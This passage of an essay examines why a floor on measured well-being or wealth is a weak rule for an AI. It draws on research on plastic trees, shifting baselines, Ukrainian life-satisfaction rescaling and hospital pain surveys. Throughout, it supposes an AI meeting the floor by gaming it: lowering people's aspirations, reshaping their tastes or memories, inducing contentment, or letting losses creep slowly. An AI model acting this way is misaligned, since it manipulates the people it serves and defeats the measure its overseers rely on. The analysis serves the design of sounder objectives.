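These equations use the same utility function, U, at every date, while consumption, C, can change over time. Arrow and colleagues acknowledge that the future depends on how people's values and preferences evolve. But with U fixed, new preferences can change only what people consume, not how much welfare they get from it. When Arrow and colleagues add population growth, they also assume that every cohort has the same preferences.

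Suppose a generation gets 3 units of welfare from each wild tree and 1 from each plastic one. An AI replaces the generation's 10 wild trees with 15 plastic ones and teaches the next generation to get 2 units from each tree of either kind.

| | 10 wild trees | 15 plastic trees |
|---|---|---|
| By the first generation's wants | 30 | 15 |
| By the second generation's wants | 20 | 30 |

The first generation had wild trees and scored 30. The second has plastic trees and also scores 30, so satisfaction has not fallen below the floor. Judged by the first generation's wants, welfare has halved from 30 to 15, but judged by the second's, it has risen by half, from 20 to 30. The wealth test gives the same conflicting results because shadow prices come from U. At the old prices society has lost 15 units, and at the new ones it has gained 10. This can happen even if the second generation doesn't dislike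 wild trees, as long as its members see no difference between wild and plastic ones.

It might seem that the remedy is to put changing wants into the model. If U depends on people's aspiration level a as well as on consumption, V depends on a too, and the equation gains a term:

dV/dt = r + Σ pᵢ (dKᵢ/dt) + pₐ (da/dt)

Higher aspirations make people less satisfied with the same things, so pₐ is negative, and lowering aspirations raises V. Under the formula, a campaign to lower people's expectations therefore counts as an investment, as building schools and bridges does. A society could cut down its forests and still satisfy the rule of non-declining welfare if it lowered expectations enough.

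In practice, statisticians who draw up wealth accounts don't measure aspirations, so a change in what people want would affect the accounts mainly through prices. A change in prices can alter a country's recorded wealth even when its stocks are untouched. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* defines real wealth per person in a way that makes it decline if fossil fuel reserves become commercially unexploitable, even though the fuel is still in the ground. A forest that people no longer cared about would similarly lose much of its value before anyone cut it down, and cutting it down would then reduce recorded wealth only slightly.

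### Teaching people to like plastic trees

In the early 1970s officials in Los Angeles County put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along the middle of a boulevard, where a new culvert had left too little soil for living ones. The planning scholar Martin Krieger wrote in his 1973 *Science* paper, "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", "My guess is that there is very little wrong with them."

Krieger argued that people learn to want rare nature. Many early American settlers had disliked and feared the wilderness that their descendants travelled long distances to see. People had learned what to admire from paintings, guidebooks and advertising. Even Niagara Falls, his main example, was partly managed, since power stations diverted much of the river and engineers were considering whether to clear away the rock that had fallen from the American side. If people had learned to want rare environments,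 he reasoned, public policy could influence them to want environments that were cheap to supply. He was also concerned about fairness, because preserving a remote wilderness costs money that could go to poorer people, many of whom would never visit it.

Krieger's proposal is the reservoir plan from the first section, made openly and for decent reasons. He wanted to spend the savings on people, whereas an AI under a welfare floor could spend them on anything.

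Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). He thought most defenders of nature had already conceded Krieger's main premise by defending forests for the human wants they served, such as recreation and beauty. That case would weaken as people got better at meeting those wants artificially. Tribe also thought this way of arguing could change the people who used it. Someone who feels an obligation to a forest but, to be heard, has to describe that feeling as an interest in hiking may come to think of it as only that.

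Tribe's deeper objection was that a society cannot use its members' wants as a fixed standard for decisions that will shape those wants. When people decide whether to keep the forest, they are partly deciding what sort of people to become, and they can't settle that by counting their present preferences. He wanted the law to recognise obligations to nature itself, perhaps by giving natural objects legal rights, and expected people's values to keep developing under such laws.

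Krieger could answer that people learn their sense of obligation too, and that a society able to teach them to like plastic trees could also teach them that they owe nothing to real ones. Tribe's proposal doesn't rule this out. He shows that satisfaction is a poor guide when the decision itself shapes what satisfies people, but he has no fixed standard to replace it and didn't claim to have one.

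### Whose business are future wants?

Economists usually assume "consumer sovereignty", taking people's preferences as given and asking only how best to satisfy them. Norton, Costanza and Bishop (1998) distinguish four versions of this assumption in *The evolution of preferences*. Some economists treat preferences as fixed, because this lets them explain all changes in behaviour by prices and incomes. Most treat them as given only for the length of a study. Others admit that preferences change but think that nobody should judge or steer them, because doing so could lead to paternalism or worse. Norton and colleagues defend a fourth version, in which a democratic society may criticise its own preferences and try to change them by open argument.

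Norton and colleagues argue mainly against the economist Robert Solow's remark that the preferences of future generations are "none of our business". They ask us to suppose that we turn every wilderness over to production. If future people still want wilderness, they can blame us. Norton and colleagues think it more likely that future people will have lost the ability to value it, and may be quite happy with theme parks and virtual reality. They will then have no complaint, but our decision will have narrowed what they are able to enjoy, whether or not they realise it.

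A floor on satisfaction detects the loss in the first case, where people know what they have lost and could perhaps restore some of it, but misses the more complete loss in the second, where they no longer want what is gone. An AI that had to clear the wilderness under this rule would therefore have a reason to make sure that people also lost their taste for it.

### Forgetting without a teacher

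The same thing can happen when nobody intends it. In a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly described how fisheries scientists lose track of decline. Each generation takes as normal the fish stocks it found at the start of its career, and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts work when stocks are smaller, and takes those as normal instead. Pauly mentions a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna caught in his mackerel nets in the waters between Denmark and Sweden. Scientists had no way of using stories like this, so the knowledge in them was lost.

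Pauly offered an argument and some anecdotes. Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in a region where fish had declined steeply over about sixty years. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had once been common.

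Some of this gap would appear even in a healthy sea. A man who has fished for forty years has had more chances of a record catch than one who has fished for five, and more time to watch a species disappear. But that is unlikely to explain a factor of 25, and it doesn't explain why the young knew so little about what their elders had seen. The researchers also asked about fish and not about satisfaction, which is the more important limitation for a welfare floor. Young fishers may earn less and resent it even if they don't know how many grouper there used to be.

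If people do judge their lives by the conditions they started with, a floor on well-being can be met even while conditions decline forever. In the earlier formula, score = 5 + c − a, suppose that each generation's aspirations settle two points below the conditions it first meets, and that conditions fall by one point per generation.

| | Conditions | Score of the old | Score of the young | Average |
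|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One generation later | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Two generations later | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Three generations later | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

The old are always disappointed and the young never are, and when the old die, their disappointment no longer lowers the average. Average welfare would fall below a floor of 7, set before the decline began, at once, but it would fall below a floor of 6.5, set after the decline was under way, only if the decline got faster. When something has been getting worse for a long time, people who set a floor today are likely to set the lower one.

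This also makes the German poverty study less reassuring. Adults who became poor did not get used to it, but grandchildren born into the same poverty would have nothing better to remember. A society can therefore adapt completely over generations even if none of its members do, and an AI could bring this about just by making its changes slowly enough.

### Have contented people lost anything?

Preferences have always changed, and nobody thinks every change is a loss. Norton and colleagues point out that a campaign against teenage smoking succeeds only if teenagers don't develop a taste for cigarettes. *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* cites smoking and drink-driving as cases where large social changes succeeded partly because people came to want different things. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) note that a city's design affects which kinds of transport people prefer,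 even after they move away. A government can't avoid influencing these preferences, since leaving the city as it is influences them too. If people came to like trams as much as they had liked cars, they would be as satisfied as before and would have cleaner air, and it would be strange to say they had been cheated.

It would be equally strange to use only the first generation's wants as the standard. Each society would then owe it to its ancestors to keep the world as they had liked it, including parts that nobody now alive would miss. The table of wild and plastic trees contains no reason to prefer its first row to its second.

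Norton and colleagues cannot consistently reject this defence entirely, because their own remedy depends on it. They imagine a desert city where people water their lawns from a shrinking aquifer. If the city charges the full cost of the water, people may let their lawns go brown and feel deprived. If it opens a garden of native plants and runs classes, they may come to like dry gardens and be just as happy. Changing preferences is attractive here for the same reason as in the case of the AI with the reservoir.

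They think the garden is acceptable because the city chooses its goal in an open, democratic process and persuades people with information they can check. They admit there is no foolproof way to tell such campaigns from attempts by narrower interests to manipulate opinion. The test would be especially hard to apply to an AI that took part in both the public discussion and the teaching.

The two cases also differ in whether the change can be undone, which is easier to check. The desert city could go back to lawns if the rains returned, but no one can restore an ancient forest within a lifetime. The economist John Krutilla had argued in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967) that technology can keep increasing the supply of manufactured goods but cannot produce more natural wonders. A society that keeps its forest can still switch to plastic trees later, but it can't get the forest back if it fells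 it and then finds that plastic is not good enough.

So people who are content with less may have lost nothing, and sometimes they will have gained. But their contentment is poor evidence of this if someone taught it to them to make the loss acceptable, because teaching that worked would have made them content whether or not the forest mattered.

### A floor under the forest itself

One way out is to protect the forest itself instead of measuring satisfaction. Economists call a rule "weak sustainability" if it protects only the total value of wealth, so that schools can make up for lost trees. "Strong sustainability" requires society to maintain natural stocks separately, at least those that nothing else can replace. The World Bank describes fertile land and clean water as irreplaceable in this sense. Norton and colleagues include a related idea, the safe minimum standard, among their tools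 for environmental policy. It requires society to keep a resource large enough to survive, though it usually allows an exception if the cost is unacceptably high.

The three kinds of floor let different things through.

| What the AI does | Floor on satisfaction | Floor on total wealth | Floor on physical stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fells a forest and teaches people to like plastic trees | Allows it | Depends on whose wants set the prices | Forbids it |
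| Lets fish decline slowly over generations | May never register it | Allows it if other assets grow enough | Forbids it |
| Mines copper and builds schools with the proceeds | Allows it if people are satisfied | Allows it if the schools are worth more | Forbids it, if copper is on the list |
| Replaces an old forest with a plantation of equal area | Allows it if people don't mind | Allows it if both have the same price | Allows it if the rule counts hectares |
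| Fences people out of the forest | Forbids it until they stop minding | Allows it if each hectare keeps its price | Allows it |

A physical floor removes the AI's reason to change people's tastes in order to comply, since making people more content doesn't add trees. But whoever writes the rule has to define what counts as a tree. Arrow and colleagues measured timber by the area of commercially available forest, which assumes that each hectare holds about the same amount of wood. That shortcut is reasonable for statistics, but as a binding rule it would let an AI replace old woodland with thin rows of saplings. The rule could include requirements on age, species and soil, but writing it would then mean going back to a long list.

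Such a floor can also be too strict. Applied literally to copper or oil, it forbids any extraction, because these stocks don't grow back. It also doesn't protect anything that isn't on the list, including people. An AI could keep every river and forest intact while making everyone miserable, which would at least violate a floor on satisfaction.

A physical floor also has Pauly's problem. If regulators in the Gulf of California set the floor at today's fish stocks, they would protect a sea that the oldest fishers regard as nearly empty. To set a higher floor, they would need old catch records or the kind of anecdote that Pauly wanted scientists to take seriously.

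The rule would also last only as long as people wanted to keep it. Norton and colleagues doubt that anyone would set aside a wilderness, or give up profits to save whales, if they expected the next generation to destroy what they had saved as soon as that became profitable. Anyone who protects a forest relies on later generations to keep caring about it. An AI forbidden to touch the trees could still teach people not to miss them, then wait for their legislature to repeal the rule.

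## Life satisfaction in Ukraine at war and in the pandemic

In 2018 Ukrainians rated their lives at 4.66 on average, on a ladder from 0 to 10. In 2023, more than a year into Russia's full-scale invasion, the average was 4.67. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) takes both figures from the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed 1,954 people in Ukraine in those two years combined. A rule that average life satisfaction must not fall below its 2018 level would have been met in 2023.

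This comparison calls for caution. Prati and Senik describe both samples as nationally representative, but they don't explain how the pollsters dealt with the millions of Ukrainians who had fled abroad, or with people living under Russian occupation. If those who had lost most were harder to reach, their absence from the sample may have held up the average. The choice of reference year also matters, because fighting in eastern Ukraine began in 2014 and 2018 was not a year of peace. If satisfaction rose after 2018 and then fell back with the invasion, it would have dropped below a floor set at its 2021 level.

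But Gallup also asked people in 2023 where on the ladder they had stood five years earlier, and the average answer was 6.56, almost two points above what Ukrainians had reported in 2018. People apparently thought their lives had become much worse, though they gave their current lives the same score as in 2018.

### The Easterlin paradox

Economists already knew a peacetime version of this puzzle. In 1974 Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, but that decades of economic growth had done little to raise average happiness. Later research found the same pattern in many other countries, though some economists, notably Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, dispute it. Easterlin also noticed that people usually say they were less happy in the past than they are now, even when surveys from that time show similar scores. In Ukraine,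 where life got worse, people remembered the past as happier.

Easterlin's own explanation is the hedonic treadmill. As people get richer they want more, so they end up no more satisfied than before. The alternative is rescaling, in which people do become more satisfied but grade their lives more strictly. Let c and a stand for conditions and aspirations as before, h for latent satisfaction and f for the way people turn a feeling into a number. In this notation, slightly adapted from Prati and Senik, reported life satisfaction on the treadmill is

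LS = f(h(c, a)),

and under rescaling it is

LS = f(h(c), a).

On the treadmill, people who come to expect less really are less disappointed, whereas under rescaling they are just as disappointed but rate their life satisfaction higher.

The reservoir formula from the first section, score = 5 + c − a, shows why the treadmill and rescaling are so hard to tell apart. Suppose war lowers both conditions (c) and aspirations (a) from 5 to 3. On the treadmill, people feel the same as before, so they still report 5. Easterlin thinks that when an interviewer asks about 2018, people recall their circumstances, not their feelings, and judge those circumstances by today's aspirations. They would then rate 2018 at 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. Under rescaling, their feelings drop from 5 to 3, but they now report every feeling, including the remembered one, two points higher than they used to. They would therefore also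 report 5 for today and 7 for 2018.

| | Hedonic treadmill | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling before the war | 5 | 5 |
| Feeling during the war | 5 | 3 |
| Score before the war | 5 | 5 |
| Score during the war | 5 | 5 |
| Life before the war, as rated during it | 7 | 7 |

The three scores are the same in both columns and close to the Ukrainian figures of 4.66, 4.67 and 6.56. Prati and Senik accept that such data cannot be used to decide between the explanations, and see no reason why both shouldn't be partly true. Research on unemployment suggests that the treadmill is at most a partial explanation. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Those who lost their jobs reported a sharp drop in satisfaction, and on average they recovered only part of it, even after finding work again.

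Average life satisfaction was an accurate measure of how Ukrainians felt if they had adapted emotionally to their circumstances, but not if they felt worse and had changed what they meant by each score.

### Correcting a score with a memory

Prati and Senik work out what the scores would look like if rescaling were the whole explanation. They assume that people match the bottom of the scale to the worst life they consider possible and the top to the best, with evenly spaced steps in between. Reported satisfaction is then

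LS = (h − k) / d.

Here the shift k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved since the base year, and the stretch d is the length of the scale relative to the base year. In the base year, k = 0 and d = 1. If the best possible life improves so that d = 1.1, someone with a latent satisfaction of 8 reports 8 / 1.1 = 7.3. If instead the whole scale moves up by two points, the same person reports 8 − 2 = 6.

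Nobody can recover h from LS alone, because k and d are unknown. A remembered score helps because it puts an old feeling on the new scale. Write R for the score people now give to their life in the previous period, and m for the amount by which memory understates the past. Then

R = (h_before − k) / d − m.

Subtracting this from the equation for the current score removes k, since both answers use the same scale:

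h_now = h_before + d × (LS − R − m).

One unknown, d, remains, so Prati and Senik solve the equation twice. First they assume that the scale can shift but not stretch. With d = 1 and their estimate of m = 0.12, Ukrainians' satisfaction in 2023, measured on the 2018 scale, is

4.66 + (4.67 − 6.56 − 0.12) = 2.65.

Then they assume that the scale can stretch or shrink but not shift. The remembered score, after adding back 0.12, is 6.68. People had rated the same year 4.66 at the time, so the scale must have shrunk to 4.66 / 6.68 = 0.70 of its former length. A score of 4.67 on the shorter scale therefore equals 0.70 × 4.67, or about 3.26, on the old one.

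So latent satisfaction fell by 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the assumption. If both ends of the scale moved down, and the top moved at least as far as the bottom, the true fall lies between the two. A fall anywhere in that range would have severely breached a floor on latent satisfaction.

### How far off are people's memories?

The correction depends on m. To estimate it, Prati and Senik recruited an online sample of about 1,600 Americans, matched to the population by age and sex, and interviewed them twice in January 2024. People rated their current lives in the first interview, and two weeks later they rated their lives as they had been at the time of the first. The second ratings were 0.12 lower on average. Hardly anyone changes their idea of the best possible life in two weeks, so Prati and Senik treat the whole gap as memory error. Unpublished data collected by Farid Anvari gave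 a similar figure for Western countries, 0.13.

They then use 0.12 for memories that go back either one year or five, which assumes that the average error doesn't grow with time. To support this assumption, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and compared the answers with what the same people had said at the time. The average error was about the same for both years. This gives the assumption some support, but people can look up their past income, and they may have more freedom to reinterpret how satisfied they were.

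Prati and Senik advise against using 0.12 outside Western countries, because Anvari found an error of more than 0.4 in South Africa. A larger error in the same direction would mean that Ukraine's decline was even larger. The decline would vanish only if Ukrainians in 2023 erred in the other direction, remembering 2018 as almost 1.9 points better than it had been. War may well lead people to idealise the years before it, and a test on Americans in an ordinary January can't rule that out, but the error would have to be about sixteen times as large as the one in that test.

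### Lockdown years with high scores

More than half of the world's people lived under lockdown at some point in 2020, and anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide. But in 75 per cent of the countries surveyed, average life satisfaction was statistically equal to its 2017–2019 level or higher, so a rule that average life satisfaction must not fall would have been met in most of them.

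In Germany the life satisfaction score for 2020 was the highest in four years. In 2022 Prati and Senik had a question added to the SOEP Innovation Sample, a large German panel, about how satisfied people had been in each of the previous five years.

| Germany | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the time | 7.67 | 7.59 | 7.61 | 7.69 |
| Score as remembered in 2022 | 7.22 | 7.29 | 7.17 | 6.58 |
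| Corrected score | 7.33 | 7.41 | 7.30 | 6.71 |

Because all these memories come from the same interview, the corrected score is the remembered score plus about 0.12. The correction replaces the answers Germans gave in 2020 with their recollections from two years later. By then they had heard a lot about how bad that year had been, which may have affected what they remembered.

French data avoid part of this problem because France's statistical institute was already asking people about the previous year when the pandemic began. It surveys about 1,800 people every quarter. Their average life satisfaction score rose from 6.60 in 2019 to 6.72 in 2020, the highest figure between 2016 and 2023. Prati and Senik's corrected series instead falls in 2020, from 6.72 to 6.61. The fall comes entirely from an allowance of 0.12 for memory error, based on American respondents' answers. French people in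 2020 gave the present and the previous year the same score, so the corrected series would have stayed flat without this allowance.

The French thought their lives were better than the year before, by between 0.13 and 0.59 points, in every year except 2020, when this sense of improvement disappeared. A year later, they rated their lives in 2020 at 5.96, well below the 6.72 they had reported at the time. The pandemic seems to have made life worse in ways the scores did not capture, but the size of the fall in France is very uncertain. Easterlin and a colleague have also suggested that Europe's scores stayed flat simply because interviewers happened to reach people when the pandemic was less severe.

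### Fifty years of American scores

The same method produces much larger corrections over longer periods. In 1959 the social scientist Hadley Cantril asked Americans to rate their lives on his ladder, both at present and as they had been five years earlier. Gallup later repeated both questions, and Prati and Senik have joined the polls into a series that runs to 2008. The average score rose from 6.6 to 7.1 over the series, but the increases coincide with switches from one poll to another. In every survey, however, Americans rated their present lives above their lives five years earlier, by 0.74 points on average. In 1964, for example, they rated their lives in 1959 at 5.92, although the average in 1959 had been 6.58.

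Prati and Senik divide the half-century into ten periods, and each of the nine steps between them adds to the corrected series. By 2004–2008 the average American stands at 12.7 on the 1959 scale if the scale has only shifted, and at 17.2 if it has only stretched. Figures above 10 are possible because the best life people could imagine in 1959 is no longer the limit. Income per head almost tripled over the same period.

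Prati and Senik don't believe American happiness more than doubled. Their corrected series assumes people never adapt, while taking the raw scores at face value assumes they never rescale. They consider both assumptions implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie in between. Small errors also accumulate over nine steps. If people understated their past happiness by 0.6 at each step instead of 0.12, the figure of 12.7 would drop to about 8.4, and an understatement of 0.8 would remove the increase. People on the hedonic treadmill would understate their past happiness in much this way, since they judge their old incomes by their new aspirations.

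If people did rescale their answers this much, a floor on the raw score would have become much stricter between 1959 and 2008 without anyone amending it. Assuming the scale only shifted, it moved up by 5.6 points, so an American of 2008 who suddenly had the satisfaction of 1959 would have reported about 1 out of 10. An AI therefore could not have taken away fifty years of progress overnight without breaching the floor. But rescaling would help an AI that took the progress away slowly, because people's standards would have time to come down again. The Ukrainian scores suggest that standards can fall by one or two points within five years.

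### Changed standards after an injury

Health researchers have studied a similar problem, called response shift, since the 1970s. A patient whose illness changes their idea of good health may give the same score before and after treatment even though their condition has changed. To detect this, researchers use a "then-test", in which they ask the patient after treatment to rate how they were before it and compare that rating with the original. Prati and Senik's method is close to a then-test for a whole country.

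Philip Brickman and colleagues published the best-known study of injury and happiness in 1978. It found that people paralysed in accidents rated themselves significantly less happy than a comparison group, although still above the middle of the scale. Prati and Senik point out that the study did not find that accident victims soon become as happy as they were before, though many people cite it as proof of this. The paralysed people also rated their life before the accident higher than uninjured people rated theirs. That could be nostalgia, or the accident could have changed what they counted as a happy life. Later studies found that people with spinal cord injuries used quality-of-life scales quite differently in the years after the injury.

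If people change their standards, a corrected score should follow events in their lives more closely than a raw one. Prati and Senik tested this on German data from the 1980s, with 27,485 yearly observations. Changes in income and events such as marriage, unemployment and bereavement explained 1.1 per cent of the variation in changes in the raw score, and 1.5 or 2.2 per cent for the corrected score, depending on the assumption about scale. In an online panel of 990 people in Britain, with a longer list of events, the figure rose from 2.8 per cent to at least 10 per cent. In the German data, the birth of a child went with a small drop in raw satisfaction but a small rise after correction, though this result reversed when Prati and Senik assumed a much larger memory error.

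This is good evidence that the corrected score contains information that the raw score lacks, but weaker evidence for rescaling. If the scale doesn't stretch, the corrected change for one person is their current score minus their remembered score, with a small adjustment. On the treadmill this difference is (5 + c_now − a) − (5 + c_before − a) = c_now − c_before, the change in the person's conditions. The corrected change would therefore track marriages and lost jobs better than the raw score even if nobody had ever rescaled. In the British panel, people also reported the year's events in the same interview in which they recalled the previous year. Someone who has just mentioned a new job may be more inclined to think that last year was worse.

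Prati and Senik also asked their American panel directly. About 42 per cent said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 20 per cent said it had fallen, and 30 per cent thought neither end of their scale had moved. People can be wrong about this, but the distinction doesn't seem to be one that only economists would make.

### Looking for rescaling without memories

In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (2025), Charlie Harrison of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre looked for a method that did not depend on people's memories. An object covers fewer marks on a ruler that has stretched. Harrison reasoned that if the happiness scale has stretched in the same way, losing a job should lower people's scores by fewer points than it used to, even if it hurts as much as ever.

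He used about 650,000 German observations from 1991 to 2022 and five events: unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. On average, the effect of an event on the score shrank by about 35 per cent. Becoming unemployed lowered the score by roughly 0.6 points in the early 1990s and by about half that by the end of the period. If the true effects stayed the same, the scale must have stretched by a factor of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, so a 7 in recent years would correspond to about 11 on the early-1990s scale.

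The effects of separation and bereavement did not clearly decline as the average did, although those estimates were also less precise. Harrison's method also can't detect a shift of the whole scale, because a shift leaves the differences between scores unchanged. He calculates that if the bottom of the scale had moved down by about four points while it stretched, Germans would be no happier than before. The true effects may also have changed, for example if unemployment has become less frightening. Harrison considers this less likely than rescaling, but one of his results fits badly with the usual explanation for rescaling, which is that rising incomes raise people's standards. If that were the cause, adjusting for income should have removed at least some of the decline, and it didn't.

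Other researchers have found less rescaling. Harrison reviews studies that used vignettes, in which people rate the life of an invented character. Since the character stays the same, a change in the ratings suggests a change in the scale, and these studies usually find only modest effects. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger compared life satisfaction with people's feelings from moment to moment, which they thought rescaling would not affect. Life circumstances had similar effects on both, so they concluded that there was little evidence of rescaling. Caspar Kaiser used people's memories of whether they had become more or less satisfied over the past year to correct for rescaling, and found that most of his estimates stayed about the same size.

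People's behaviour is further evidence. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that people who report low satisfaction are more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. If the slope of that line stayed the same for decades, that would count against the scale having stretched, but not against it having shifted. Suppose the chance of leaving a job falls by one percentage point for every point of latent satisfaction. If the scale stretches to twice its length, each reported point covers two points of latent satisfaction, so the chance falls by two percentage points per reported point. If the scale only shifts, the slope stays the same. Even as evidence against stretching, a constant slope would count only if leaving a job had not become easier or more acceptable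 in the meantime.

The Ukrainian puzzle remains, because the studies that find little rescaling mostly concern ordinary life in rich countries, and an invasion changes what people think possible far more than a pay rise does. If the explanation in Ukraine is a mixture of treadmill and rescaling, average latent satisfaction in 2023 was between about 2.7 and 4.7. A floor on the raw score would have been met whichever value in that range was true.

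### A floor that asks about the past

The problem can be fixed inexpensively by adding survey questions. Prati and Senik recommend asking people every year how satisfied they are, and immediately afterwards how satisfied they were a year ago. They also recommend asking at least once about satisfaction two weeks earlier, to measure how accurately people remember. A welfare floor could then depend on the difference between people's current and remembered scores.

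This would work well against several of the evasions in the reservoir example, where everyone scored 7 before the flood. Leaving aside errors of memory, the answers afterwards would be:

| How the AI restores the score to 7 | Score now | Life before the flood, as rated now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It restores conditions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| It lowers aspirations from 5 to 3 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| It gets people to report every feeling two points higher | 7 | 9 | −2 |
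| It induces contentment | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The second row relies on Easterlin's view that people judge their former circumstances by their current aspirations. If he is right, the floor would detect lowered aspirations as well as rescaling, and nobody would have to determine which had happened. It would also stop penalising the poor village from the section on Bengal, where people's score dropped from 7 to 5 when they learned to expect more. They would now give their former life a 5 as well, so the difference would be zero. The old fishers in the Gulf of California could report that things had been better when they were young, and the chain of comparisons would preserve their reports after they died.

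Induced contentment would still pass a test that asks people to compare the present with the past. So would replacing wild forests with plastic trees, since people who have stopped caring about the forests won't remember them as better. The test also leaves out people who died in a war, because they can't compare it with peace.

An AI bound by the new rule would also have a reason to lower the remembered score. In the second row, it would have to lower it from 9 to 7. It could persuade people that their old houses had been damp, cramped and far from work, perhaps without lying. An assistant that chooses which photographs to show people, or helps them write about their past, could leave out the better parts. Small changes would be enough, because the corrected series adds up every year's comparison. If people remembered each previous year as 0.1 points worse than they otherwise would have,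 the series would be one point too high after ten years.

Changing whom people compare themselves with would be less effective. Harrison mentions Mark Fabian's suggestion that such rescaling, which he calls "scale norming", is sometimes deliberate, as when people practise gratitude for not being ill. An AI could encourage such exercises widely. But if everyone starts comparing themselves with the sick, they will rate both their present and their past more generously, and the difference between the two will stay the same. Stretching the scale would help the AI more. If it made people aware of both much better and much worse lives than they had imagined, so that their scale covered twice the range, a loss of two points would look like a loss of one. The AI would then only have to hide the remaining point by influencing people's memories.

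The question about two weeks ago would not reliably expose this, because an AI could alter only older memories. A better check is to ask people about facts they reported at the time and compare their answers with the record, as Prati and Senik did for income. A survey could do the same with housing, health and hours of work. If people began to misremember these things in one direction, statisticians would know that something was wrong. But this check would miss an AI that left memories of these facts intact and convinced people that they had been unhappy at the time.

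## Hospitals paid for patient satisfaction, and contentment from drugs

Comparing the present with the past does not reveal induced contentment. Even a perfect measure of feelings would not help, because an effective drug raises latent well-being too. In the reservoir example, the families would really feel like a 7, even though their houses are still under water.

Doctors give patients this kind of relief every day, mostly for good reasons. In the 2010s, many American doctors came to believe the government was rewarding hospitals for giving too much of it.

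### Three questions about pain

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. In 2006 it launched HCAHPS, a national survey of recently discharged hospital patients. CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018) describes how Congress tied hospital payments to the survey. From July 2007, hospitals had to submit survey data to get their full annual payment increase, but patients' answers did not affect the amount. CMS began publishing results in 2008. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made payment depend partly on the results, starting with patients discharged in October 2012.

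Three of the questions were about pain. Patients first said whether they had needed medicine for it, and 73 per cent had. Those patients then reported how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. They could answer never, sometimes, usually or always, and a hospital earned credit only for "always". Neither question mentioned opioids, but a patient might think that a doctor who withheld a strong drug had not done "everything they could".

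Two CMS officials, Tefera and Lehrman (2016), in *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse. The CMS Perspective*, worked out how much money depended on the answers. Pain was one of eight equally weighted topics, the survey made up a quarter of a hospital's performance score, and the score affected 1.75 per cent of its basic Medicare payments:

1/8 × 25% × 1.75% ≈ 0.055%

For a hospital with $100 million in such payments, that is about $55,000. The stakes were slightly higher than this, because good hospitals could win money that others lost. For 2017 Medicare withheld 2 per cent of these payments from about 3,000 hospitals, about $1.8 billion in all, and distributed it according to their scores. The best hospital had a net gain of just over 4 per cent and the worst a net loss of 1.83 per cent, according to a CMS fact sheet (2016). The best hospital therefore got back about three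 times what Medicare had withheld from it. At that rate, a perfect score on pain was worth about 0.2 per cent of basic payments.

In 2014 Senator Charles Grassley asked whether the survey was encouraging improper prescribing. CMS (2014) replied that it knew of no evidence beyond anecdotes, and that hospitals should not use the survey to judge individual doctors. Hospitals could still match patients' answers to hospital records, and Tefera and Lehrman conceded that CMS could discourage this but not prevent it. The American Hospital Association (2016) argued that clinicians took the link to payment, however small the sum, as encouragement to give pain medication. It wanted CMS to suspend the link and keep publishing the scores.

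CMS did so in November 2016. It still maintained that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect", but said it wanted to remove any financial pressure that clinicians might feel (CMS, 2016). In January 2018 it also reworded the questions to ask patients how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure for the HCAHPS* (2017) describes a trial of the new wording in 51 hospitals. Hospitals that did well on the old questions tended to do well on the new ones, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.62.

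Critics thought that even these questions might push staff to prescribe. Congress agreed, and in 2018 it barred questions about how staff discussed pain with patients unless the questions took account of whether patients had been told about the risks of opioids and the alternatives. It also stopped CMS from publishing the answers already coming in, as HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018) reported. CMS dropped the pain questions for patients discharged from October 2019. CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Changes and Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2024) lists the topics that count towards payment through fiscal year 2026, and pain is not among them. Dropping the questions removed a suspected incentive to overtreat pain, but it also ended the agency's national measure of whether hospitals were controlling pain.

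### Did the payments change prescribing?

The main evidence that satisfaction ratings led to unnecessary opioid prescribing comes from doctors. *Impact of Patient Satisfaction Ratings on Physicians and Clinical Care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) analysed an online survey of a state medical society. Of the 155 doctors who replied, 59 per cent said their pay was linked to satisfaction ratings, and almost half thought that pressure for better scores led to inappropriate care, including unnecessary opioids. But the respondents made up less than 4 per cent of the society's members, and doctors with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. More than half of the respondents worked in emergency departments, whose patients are included in the HCAHPS survey only if they then stay in the hospital overnight.

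Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* gave similar accounts. One doctor seemed to think that a hospital would not get paid unless it had controlled the patient's pain. This greatly exaggerates the money at stake, but believing it can change doctors' behaviour as much as if it were true.

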